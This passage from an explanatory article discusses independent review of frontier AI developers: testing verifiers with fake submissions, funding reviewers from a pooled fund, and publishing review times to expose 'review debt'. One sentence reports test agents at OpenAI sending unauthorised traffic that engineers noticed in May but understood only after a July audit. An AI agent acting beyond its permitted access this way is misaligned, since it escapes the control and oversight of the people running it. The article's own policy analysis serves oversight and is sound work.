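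A weak fake would show whether verifiers looked at all, though they might recognise the model, and it wouldn't test how well they examine a frontier system. Such tests matter more in AI because the market is so small. A verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, whereas a commercial ethics board can have hundreds of clients. Like Anthropic, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying reviewers from a pooled fund. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing did much of its own safety checking on the aircraft for the regulator, and two crashes killed 346 people.

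#### Publish how long reviews take

Published review times would show whether an agency is slow only if they separated the agency's time from the developer's. At the VA hospital, researchers' late replies caused most of the extreme delays, which a single total would not have shown.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long a developer took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to check it, though they don't claim that checking must be faster than building. They want to detect "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems found in the last. For instance, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Three of the four authors disclose an interest in such records, because they work on tools for reviewing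 decisions.

A reviewer can shorten its published review time by doing less work, and a developer can start the clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor keep the original timestamps and define what counts as a complete review before it begins. They also propose publishing how many decisions changed after someone objected. If an agency's average review fell from 30 days to 12 and the number of changed decisions fell to zero, readers would have good reason to suspect that it had stopped reviewing carefully.
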